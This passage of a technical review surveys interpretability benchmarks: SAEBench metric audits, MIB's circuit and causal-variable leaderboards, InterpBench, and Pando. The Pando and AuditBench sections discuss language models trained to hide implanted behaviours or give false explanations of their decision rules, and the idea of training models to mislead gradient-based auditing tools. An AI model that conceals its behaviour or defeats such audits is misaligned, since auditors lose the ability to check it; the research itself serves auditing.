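| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, k = 16 | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | not tested |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | not tested |

Sparse probing did best, although its scores saturated. With 16 latents, almost all trained SAEs had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, while their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. At its standard setting, TPP had no relation to quality and tracked the rarer features better than the ones the SAEs were supposed to have learned.

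At N = 10, the oracle's SCR score ranked below those of 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although the metric otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. This is probably because the oracle represents the unwanted feature with a single latent, so deleting ten latents also removes nine others, some of which may carry information the probe needs. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents loses less. If this is right, deleting a fixed number of latents penalises SAEs for concentrating a feature in one latent, which SCR should reward. The penalty would also grow with N, which would fit the negative correlation at N = 500.

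Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with GT-MCC at N = 10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how often the artificial features fired or how much their strength varied. He considers this range too large to be noise, but each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs and one seed. Rank correlations from five points vary so much that the difference could be due to chance.

### Is GT-MCC a sound reference?

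GT-MCC compares directions rather than codes, so it avoids two failures of the ordinary mean correlation coefficient. Correlated features don't inflate it, because the true directions are nearly perpendicular even when two features often fire together. Small samples don't inflate it either, because it is computed without samples. A dictionary of random directions would score about 0.15 at most, well below any of the trained SAEs.

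However, because GT-MCC ignores the codes, it misses some failures. Suppose we shuffled the oracle's directions among its latents, so that the latent that fires for "dog" now adds the direction for "France". The SAE's reconstructions would be useless, but GT-MCC would still be 1, because the pairing step matches directions regardless of which latents they belong to. GT-MCC also doesn't change when a latent fires too often. Mixtures of features can score highly too. A latent whose direction is d₁ + 0.5d₂ still scores 0.89 if the two features are perpendicular.

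Unlike GT-MCC, GT-F1 uses the codes, and the two measures imply different ideal levels of sparsity for an SAE. As the number of active latents rose, GT-F1 fell for four of the five SAE types, while GT-MCC rose slightly or levelled off. Chanin counts a metric as valid if it follows either one. This is a generous standard for sparse probing, whose score on single features with k = 16 correlated at 0.49 with GT-MCC but −0.22 with GT-F1. The probe learns its own threshold, so sparse probing, like GT-MCC, tolerates latents that fire too often, which may explain part of the correlation between them.

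The evidence that the artificial data is realistic is also partly circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the data's realism by showing that SynthSAEBench reproduces results from SAEBench, such as the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin, who co-authored both benchmarks, then uses SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench's metrics. Every feature in the artificial data is a single fixed direction, but some concepts in a language model may not be. These problems affect the oracle result less, because the oracle is perfect by either measure and a sound metric should not rank it below SAEs with visible errors.

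### Why sae-probes did best

Of the metrics that go beyond reconstruction, sae-probes was among the least noisy, separated different SAEs best and had the clearest signal for similar ones. Chanin credits its 113 datasets and its cross-validated regularisation, but he did not test them separately. If the tasks are equally noisy, going from the original version's 35 tasks to 113 should reduce noise by a factor of about √(113/35) = 1.8. That is close to the improvement with five latents (from 0.003 to 0.002), but with one latent the noise fell from 0.009 to 0.001, so something else probably helped too.

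sae-probes still has trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. Only the versions with one and five latents passed the test on Matryoshka variants, while those with 2, 10 and 16 latents had variant shares of 0.14 to 0.17. With 16 latents, a different variant scored highest for each training seed. The 113 text datasets can't be used with artificial activations, so the evidence from known features applies to sparse probing in general and not to sae-probes itself.

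Chanin also showed what sae-probes cannot detect by taking a published SAE and either shuffling its decoder or replacing its weights with random ones, while keeping the number of active latents the same. He used fewer datasets and latents than usual for some metrics, so these scores are not comparable with those in the reseeding table.

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
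|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three metrics use only the encoder, so they cannot detect a broken decoder. Their scores for random weights are also high enough that someone who saw only the score might mistake the SAE for a weak but working one. RAVEL, SCR and TPP all detected both kinds of damage. SCR and TPP can therefore distinguish a working SAE from a broken one, even though they rank working SAEs badly. Of the six metrics, only RAVEL both depends on the decoder and did reasonably well elsewhere in the audit, but its SAEBench version supports only Gemma-2-2B in Chanin's tests.

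### Limits of the audit and the response to it

Chanin names several limitations. The four very different SAEs each had one training seed, and the similar ones had three, the minimum for splitting the variance. Their 300 million tokens of training may also have been too few for the scores to settle. The training experiments used a single language model, and only the reseeding test covered others. Automated interpretability and RAVEL could not be tested on artificial data, because the first needs real text and the second needs a language model to intervene on. For these two, the audit shows how repeatable the scores are but cannot check them against a known answer.

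SAEBench's maintainers added sae-probes before the audit appeared. SAEBench's documentation from early May 2026 lists sae-probes alongside SCR and TPP, and it is unclear whether later versions have dropped SCR or TPP. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) still reported both as part of the default suite.

### Good scores without the same features

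Ghosh and colleagues asked whether SAEs that score alike have also learned the same features. They trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often scored close to the 500-million-token ones on reconstruction and sparse probing. With more data, scores on automated interpretability, SCR and RAVEL rose for some SAEs and fell for others, while TPP scores hardly changed.

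The features changed much more. Ghosh and colleagues matched each SAE's latents one-to-one with those of the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, then counted the pairs that met a strict similarity threshold. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of pairs met it after 5 million tokens of training and 29% after 50 million. Two SAEs can therefore have similar scores while sharing almost no features.

The 29% figure is hard to judge without knowing how well two SAEs trained on all the data would match. Paulo and Belrose, whose work Chanin cites, found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. They used different SAEs, so the comparison is rough, but the match at 50 million tokens may already be close to the achievable maximum. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that training on less data leads to the same features in the long run if all the best solutions share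 one set of features and training finds one of those solutions. The disagreement between seeds suggests that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

Reproducibility can also mean that a latent keeps firing when the wording changes. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. They studied TopK SAEs, which keep k latents for each input. As k rose from 32 to 128, the probability of firing on the paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497 for rare latents in GPT-2, averaged over three dictionary sizes. Reconstruction improved over the same range.

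The likely cause is that rare latents often barely make the top k, so a small change in wording can push them out. Among active latents, those closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94.1% of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%. An extra training objective that keeps such latents above their closest competitors raised the probability for rare latents by 8.83 percentage points, with little effect on reconstruction. None of SAEBench's evaluations tests for this stability. Huang and colleagues caution that some rare latents may represent the wording itself, in which case they should stop firing when the text is paraphrased.

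## MIB, a public leaderboard for circuits and causal variables

SAEBench can only compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with one another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares a wider range of methods on two tracks, each with a public leaderboard. The circuit track ranks methods for finding the components and connections that a model uses for a task. The causal-variable track ranks methods for finding where a model's activations hold one intermediate quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

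### Tasks, prompt pairs and a private test set

Both tracks use four tasks:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI):** complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- **Arithmetic:** add or subtract numbers of up to two digits.
- **Multiple choice:** pick the letter of the right answer, which the prompt itself states.
- **ARC:** answer school science questions, split into an easy and a challenge set.

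The causal-variable track adds part of the RAVEL test. Many researchers had already studied IOI and arithmetic, so a method might do well on those tasks only because researchers had spent years adapting it to them. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two tasks because hardly anyone had studied them.

MIB uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small transformer trained to contain a known circuit. It focuses on models with at least 75% accuracy on a task, because a model that fails the task may have no working mechanism to find.

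Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, which supply the replacement activations for the tests. The counterfactuals partly define the task, so teams that chose their own would be solving different problems. If the counterfactual swaps in a random name, for instance, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random one.

Teams find their circuits on training data, tune them on validation data and can check them on a public test set. They then upload them to a server, which scores them on a private test set so that nobody can choose settings by looking at the answers. The private IOI prompts use names and objects absent from the public ones, which exposes circuits that work only for familiar words.

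### Activation patching on one prompt pair

In the circuit track, the counterfactual for the sentence about Mary and John replaces the second "John" with a third name, as in "Bob gave an apple to". The sentence then gives no basis for predicting "Mary" rather than "John".

Activation patching measures how much one component contributes to the original preference:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual and store its activations.
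2. Run it on the original and record m, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". (A logit is a model's raw score for a token.) Suppose m is 4.
3. Run the original again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one. Later components recompute as usual.
4. Record the change in m. If it falls to 3, the component has an effect of 1.

The replacement is an activation that the model produces on a similar sentence. Overwriting with zeros can mislead. Yavuz (2026) found an example in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut a small model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly constant, so there was no evidence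 that they carried information about the particular city.

To test a whole circuit C, the benchmark patches everything outside it. Its faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅))/(m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for the fully patched one and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75.

### Two scores over ten circuit sizes

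A faithfulness score depends on what share of the connections the researcher keeps. One method might score 0.6 with 1% of the connections and 0.7 with 5%, while another scores 0.3 and 0.95, so the first method would win at 1% and the second at 5%. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and summarise the resulting curve.

They use two summaries because researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted the components that help the model succeed, and others wanted every component with a strong effect, including those that push towards the wrong answer. Leaving out the harmful components can make a circuit prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which gives a faithfulness above 1. With C_k as the circuit that contains a share k of the connections, the scores are

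CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards high faithfulness without limit. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the full model, so the best score is zero. CMD suits someone who also wants to explain the model's mistakes, which can be common. Llama gets 122 of the 586 public ARC-Challenge test questions wrong, according to *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026).

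Both scores approximate the integral by joining the ten points with straight lines, so half the weight falls between the last two sizes, 50% and 100%. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 between those sizes. By the same calculation, it should get a CMD of about 0.75, and Mueller and colleagues' random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

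Small circuits, which researchers usually care about most, have little effect on the scores. A method that recovered nothing with 1% of the connections and everything with 2% would have a CMD of 0.014, which is almost perfect. CPR also lets faithfulness above 1 at one size offset low faithfulness at another. If faithfulness is 0 up to a size of 20%, 3 at 50% and 1 at 100%, the CPR is 1.45, well above the 1.00 of a method that matches the model exactly at every size.

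### Which circuit methods did best

Patching connections separately takes one model run per connection, so most methods approximate the result. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying gradients by the difference between the two prompts' activations. Two versions with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) average the gradients over several steps between the prompts, either at the inputs or at each layer's activations. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns which connections to keep, and information flow routes use the similarity between components' outputs and inputs, without intervening on the model.

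The table shows some of Mueller and colleagues' results. The first column shows how well each method ranked the true connections above the others in the model with a known circuit. The other columns are CMD scores, for which lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC Easy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
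| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

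Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG on inputs first on average for both CPR and CMD. On IOI, the leading methods' CMD scores are so close to zero that they barely differ. Circuits built from whole components did worse than circuits built from connections, probably because adding one component adds all its outgoing connections and uses up the size allowance.

Exact patching measures the effects that EAP only estimates, but surprisingly, it did badly everywhere except on GPT-2, where it had the best CMD. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also suspect that testing connections one at a time poorly predicts their joint effect.

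*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from GPT-2, where certain attention heads copy the right name to the output and backup heads take over if those are disabled. When the researchers patched each group separately and let the rest of the model recompute, the backups appeared more important than the main heads, with an effect of 0.74 compared with 0.14. When they also held samples of later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the main heads had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

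### InterpBench's known circuits

For the first column of the table, Mueller and colleagues followed *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Networks compiled from short programs also have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, so Gupta and colleagues used them as blueprints for 85 of the models instead of using them directly. They based the last model on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

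Their procedure, strict interchange intervention training, assigns each part of the blueprint to a component of a new transformer and leaves the other components without a role. It then trains the transformer on three penalties:

1. **Interchange:** patch the same part in the blueprint and the transformer with its value from another input, and penalise any difference between their outputs.
2. **Strictness:** patch a component that has no role, and penalise any departure from the correct output.
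3. **Behaviour:** run the transformer without patching, and penalise wrong answers.

The second penalty is new. Without it, the assigned components can pass every interchange test while the supposedly idle components still affect the answer, as Gupta and colleagues found in networks trained the older way. With strict training, patching the idle components had little effect, and the weight distribution looked much more like an ordinary network's than a compiled one's.

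They compared five discovery methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which intervenes on connections and discards those that matter little, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits worked out by hand found the two about equal. EAP did poorly, while EAP-IG was not significantly different from ACDC. They conclude that EAP-IG is "as good as ACDC", but the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two methods are equally good.

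Known answers let researchers count wrong connections, which CPR and CMD cannot measure. But Gupta and colleagues noticed unusually small gradients in their models, perhaps because they trained until every intervention gave the right answer. This may explain why some gradient methods did badly. A method that fails because of gradients that ordinary training would not produce might still work on large models, although Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case test in which a method that fails will also fail on large models. Some components outside the circuits also had an effect when the researchers used zeros instead of counterfactual activations, so the known answers are not entirely reliable.

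Each of these models performs only one task, and strict training removes the backups and shared components that complicate natural circuits. This difference seems to matter, since exact patching scored below a random ranking on the known IOI circuit but almost perfectly on GPT-2. InterpBench is better suited to finding faults in a method than to predicting its rank on a language model.

### Testing a claimed causal variable

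A submission to the other track starts from a simple algorithm the model might be following, such as column addition with a carried one. It supplies a featurizer, an invertible function that turns an activation into a list of features, and names the features that are supposed to hold a given variable in the algorithm. The features can be neurons (here, the activation's own coordinates), directions or SAE latents.

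The test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching restricted to those features:

1. Run the model on 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and on 30 + 47, where it is 0.
2. Work out what the algorithm would return for 17 + 25 with the carry from the other sum. The answer is 32 instead of 42.
3. Run the model on 17 + 25 again, replace only the named features with their values from the other sum, and convert the result back into an activation.
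4. Count a success if the model answers 32.

The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the intervention succeeds. Replacing the whole activation could also bring over the wrong digits. Some pairs separate variables that usually go together. In multiple choice, for example, the two inputs differ in both the position of the right option and the letters, so transferring the position gives a different answer from transferring the letter.

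Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a set of perpendicular directions by maximising this accuracy on training data. For neurons, principal components and SAE latents, Mueller and colleagues kept the features fixed and trained a mask to select the best ones. The results below are percentages for Llama, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Features | Answer position, multiple choice | Answer position, ARC Easy | Carried one | City's continent |
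|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Plain neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| SAE latents | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

DAS had an advantage because it built its features for the variable in question. The comparison between neurons and SAE latents is fairer because both used the same mask training. SAE latents did worse than neurons on all four variables. As with probing, however, the researchers supplied the concept, so the track does not test whether SAEs help people discover concepts.

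A low score doesn't necessarily count against the method. On Gemma, no method beat chance at finding the variable for the carried 1 in arithmetic problems, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that it may not exist in either model.

### Later submissions and a change of leader

A shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop brought the first outside entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit methods from three teams and two causal-variable methods from a fourth. One circuit team averaged the scores of four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI with GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between resamples of the training data. Its method did well on CMD in most cases but did worse than plain EAP on multiple choice with Llama (0.45 compared with 0.09).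 Arad and colleagues saw "no clear winner", and many entries covered only a few of the tasks.

The causal-variable entries added nonlinear functions to DAS. On Llama, one entry raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country, but did not improve on DAS for the carried 1 in addition. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible featurizer may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, the same problem that control tasks were designed to expose in probes. Running the featurizer on a random network would help check for this.

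The circuit ranking changed much more in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a gradient method that had the best CMD on three of Llama's five tasks and the second best on the other two. In September, Arora and colleagues took first place on the official leaderboard with Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), which had an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns one ranking for all circuit sizes. At each training step it picks a random circuit size, mostly patches the components ranked below that cutoff, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the right answer.

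A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits preferred the right answer several times as strongly as the full model did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute most of MAttr's lead in CPR to this overshoot. They compared MAttr's released circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, on the public test set. Summed over 12 combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD was 1.0 for MAttr and 9.1 for JuntaLearner. MAttr's average CMD was therefore about 0.92, worse than a random ranking would get. The private test set could not have prevented this, because the weakness is in the CPR formula.

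MAttr does find something, since it still beat JuntaLearner on the benchmark's tasks when Vaidyanathan and colleagues capped faithfulness at 1 and gave small circuits more weight. JuntaLearner did better on two new scores. One measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is patched, and the other subtracts from this the damage that the patching does to other tasks. Each method does well on what it was trained for, since MAttr patches everything outside the circuit and JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports such measures separately because they can disagree.

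### Several circuits for one behaviour

Ranking circuits by faithfulness does not establish whether there is a single correct one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each of these circuits could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. Interchange interventions did not identify a unique explanation either, since two different algorithms reached perfect accuracy, with 159 ways of placing them in the network.

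Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. Language models are far larger but also perform many tasks, so we cannot infer from these counts how ambiguous their circuits are. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) provides more direct evidence by reporting two explanations of IOI in a language model that both achieve perfect accuracy but share only 4.1% of their combined parts.

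Yavuz measured ambiguity within small groups of neurons in three language models with one to two billion parameters. In one example, the question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in the activations of 12 selected neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for this and other two-step questions. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone.

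Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a small initial preference and in 4 of 13 with a larger one. The study is small, and Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger preferences after seeing some of the data. Still, the results suggest that part of the ambiguity arises because a small change is enough to alter an uncertain answer.

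Méloux and colleagues consider whether a unique explanation is needed. If the aim is to predict or change a model's output, any circuit that does so reliably may be good enough. A high MIB score supports the claim that a circuit's components are sufficient on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour depends on them alone. Patching the circuit itself, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues do, tests for sole dependence more directly, because a behaviour that survives must have another route through the model.

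## Pando, a benchmark with misleading explanations

MIB's leaderboards rank methods by how well they locate a mechanism inside a model. An auditor often just wants to know what rule a model uses to approve or refuse requests. If asking the model or studying a few of its decisions would reveal the rule, a tool that examines the model's internals can get undeserved credit for finding it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. To control for it, they trained 720 small language models to follow known rules and to give true, false or no reasons for their answers.

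### When the answer is already available

*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with implanted behaviours that they were trained not to confess to. An AI agent investigating these models still did best with black-box tools, which only exchange text with the model. Some tools that did well in isolation did not help the agent. Zhong and colleagues object that such benchmarks neither control what a model reveals about itself nor limit the number of questions. This makes it hard to tell how much a white-box tool, which reads the model's internals, has contributed.

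They also derive a limit on that contribution. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, and Y the model's decision on a new input X. For the best possible predictor, adding the tool raises accuracy by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information W gives about Y to someone who already knows the rest. If the explanation and the examples settle the answer, I is zero and no tool can help. Real auditors fall short of the best possible predictor, however, so a tool can also help by drawing attention to something the examples already contain.

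### Building the models

Zhong and colleagues built each model in four steps:

1. Choose one of three scenarios: buying a car, picking a film, or judging whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers.
2. Draw a random decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A tree of depth d tests d different fields before it reaches a yes or a no.
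3. Fine-tune Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 of the tree's decisions, phrased in about 1,000 ways. Discard the model if its accuracy is not above 95% on new inputs in an unfamiliar format.
4. In the faithful condition, follow each training answer with the true reason. In the unfaithful condition, take the reason from a second tree that shares no fields with the first. In the third condition, train on bare answers.

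There are 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth and condition, for a total of 720. As with the transformers that Gupta and colleagues built around known circuits, the researchers know the right answer, but here they know only the rule, not which components carry it out.

An invented rule of depth 2 for buying a car shows how the explanations differ.

| | Price up to $50,000 | Price above $50,000 |
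|---|---|---|
| New | yes | no |
| Used | no | yes |

The model answers yes for a used car priced at $60,000 with all-wheel drive and a fuel economy of 30 miles per gallon. The true explanation is "because condition = Used and price > 50,000". If the second tree tests drivetrain and fuel economy, the false explanation might be "because drivetrain = AWD and mpg < 35".

If the price drops to $40,000, the answer changes to no, and the true reason changes too. The false reason stays the same because the drivetrain and fuel economy haven't changed.

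### Ten examples and one tool

For each model, an agent sees ten random inputs with the model's answers and has to predict its answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 reads the ten examples and writes down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to the rest. The black-box baseline gets only the ten input-output pairs. Every other language-model agent gets the same pairs plus the output of one tool on the same inputs:

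- **Gradient:** how strongly the words of each field affect the gap between the logits for yes and no.
- **RelP:** the same kind of score, with a modified gradient based on layer-wise relevance propagation.
- **Logit lens:** the tokens that each layer's activations would produce if they were the last layer's.
- **SAE latents:** the latents with the most influence on the answer, with their automatic descriptions.
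- **Circuit tracing:** a graph of learned features that connects the input to the answer.
- **Own explanation:** the model's continuation after "yes, because" or "no, because".

Two simple methods don't use a language model, like the ordinary classifiers in the probing tests. Nearest neighbour copies the answer of the most similar example. Tree voting draws 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and takes a vote among the rest.

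The table gives the percentage of held-out decisions each agent predicted correctly. The last column is an F1 score for naming the right fields, on the models trained without explanations.

| Agent | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Right fields (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
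| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Input-output pairs only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Tree voting | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 | – |

When the model's explanations were true, they were the best guide. When they were missing or false, RelP beat the baseline by about four or five points, and the plain gradient beat it by about three. The other white-box tools stayed close to the baseline or fell below it. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either side for most agents, so the intervals for the plain gradient and the baseline overlap. However, every agent was tested on the same models, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive.

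Tree voting makes the gradient results look less impressive. Without using the model's internals, it roughly matched the plain gradient in all three conditions and came within 0.2 points of RelP when explanations were false. It does have the advantage of using the fact that the rule is a tree, which the language-model agents were not told. Still, some of RelP's lead over the baseline may come from helping GPT-5.1 make better use of the ten examples. The field scores are stronger evidence that gradients add information, since RelP identified the right fields much better than tree voting did.

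RelP's lead in accuracy peaked at about 6.5 points for trees of depth 2 and shrank to 3.6 at depth 4, where all the agents scored between 57% and 61%. A tree of depth 4 contains 15 tests, which is too many for an agent to reconstruct from ten examples, even if it knows which fields matter. With three examples instead of ten, RelP led by about ten points.

### Reading the topic instead of the decision

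To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues converted each tool's output into an importance score for every field and analysed what affected the scores. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 55.5% of the variance in RelP's scores and 19.0% in the plain gradient's, but only 2.3% in the logit lens's. The logit lens's scores depended mainly on which field was being scored (46.8%), regardless of which rule the model followed.

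One model's rule was to buy any used car. RelP correctly gave "condition" the highest score. The SAE latents listed for the same model included some about the condition of goods, but also many about BMWs, car models and vehicle safety, which fire on any text about cars. The agent could not tell which latents affected the decision.

Two features of the set-up may have put these tools at a disadvantage. First, the SAEs came from the original Gemma model, not the fine-tuned ones, although mixing general text into the fine-tuning data did not improve their results. Second, the analysis scored the logit lens by the token for a field's name, such as "brand", so detecting the decisive value, such as "BMW", would not count.

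### Criteria for a fair comparison

Zhong and colleagues argue that a benchmark for auditing tools needs an exact right answer and control over what the model's explanations reveal. They also argue that each tool should beat a black-box baseline with the same inputs and budget. They score predictions of behaviour because a plausible explanation may not help anyone predict what the model will do. They trained the rules into the weights instead of stating them in the prompt, where a tool could read them.

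As a last precaution, Zhong and colleagues varied incidental choices, and the gradient methods mostly stayed ahead across three scenarios, three input formats and budgets of 3 to 50 examples. The benchmark fixes the inputs, whereas a real auditor would choose each question based on the previous answers. Zhong and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### What the false explanations test

The false explanations directly mislead only one of the tools, the agent that read the model's explanation. That agent scored 8.8 points above the baseline when explanations were true and 1.9 points below it when they were false. A benchmark built only from truthful models would have ranked it first.

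A drop of 1.9 points is small for an agent that reads systematically false reasons. The agent named fields from the false explanation more often than other irrelevant fields (21.8% against 15.2%), but it also had ten correct answers to check the explanations against. The explanations may also have been easy to distrust because the same false reason can accompany a yes on one input and a no on another, as the car example shows. A false rule that usually agreed with the real one would be harder to detect and make a tougher test.

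The other tools never receive the false text, so for them the condition tests whether learning to give false reasons changes the internal signals those tools use. It apparently did not, since the RelP agent named the false fields 5.7% of the time and other irrelevant fields 5.1% of the time, a difference that was not significant. But these models were not trained to produce misleading gradients. A benchmark could include such training by penalising large gradients on the real fields, which would show whether RelP still works on the resulting models.

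In the condition without explanations, the models' continuations of "yes, because" or "no, because" may still contain occasional hints about the rule. The agent that read them did slightly better than the baseline, both at predicting decisions (76.4% against 75.0%) and at naming the right fields, but both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

In practice an auditor would use several sources at once. Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to build a better auditor, and the best of its 78 variants combined RelP with the model's own explanation. When the explanations were false, this variant scored 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for RelP alone, so false explanations did not noticeably hurt an auditor that also had RelP's scores.

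### Do planted rules resemble learned ones?

Zhong and colleagues argue that Pando's simplicity makes failures informative, although they do not claim that language models naturally store decision trees. They reason that a tool that cannot recover a planted rule about ten labelled fields is unlikely to work in a real audit. Successes are less informative because they can depend on that simplicity. For example, summing gradients over a field's words works because each field has its own words in the input, which many real concepts lack.

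The argument from failure assumes that the planted rules are easier to read than natural ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *How to train your model organism*. They re-examined the 80 car-buying models trained without explanations and found that fine-tuning had damaged them. The models' scores on a test of chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Another language model could tell their written reasoning on maths problems from the original's about 77% of the time, where chance is 50%.

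Wang and colleagues then retrained all 80 models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The retrained models followed the same rules with much less damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. In one model whose rule depended heavily on brand, the token "BMW" rose from an average rank of 22.6 to 7.9 in the lens's output for BMWs that the model rejected. The agent's accuracy with the lens rose from 56% to 76%.

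The correlation across 80 models and the selected example suggest that a tool can fail on Pando partly because of how the researchers trained the models. They do not establish that the lens would now beat the baseline on average.

Wang and colleagues also found that many rules are simpler than their depth implies. Both fields matter in the invented car rule, but price would be irrelevant if both yes answers were in the row for new cars. Four of the six ways to place two yes answers in that table leave only one field that matters. Among the real trees of depth 2, 10 out of 20 reduced exactly to a single field, contrary to Zhong and colleagues' statement that a rule of depth d depends on exactly d fields. Such rules are easy to guess from examples alone, so a tool can help less. The field scores are not affected, because they count a field as relevant only if changing it changes the answer.

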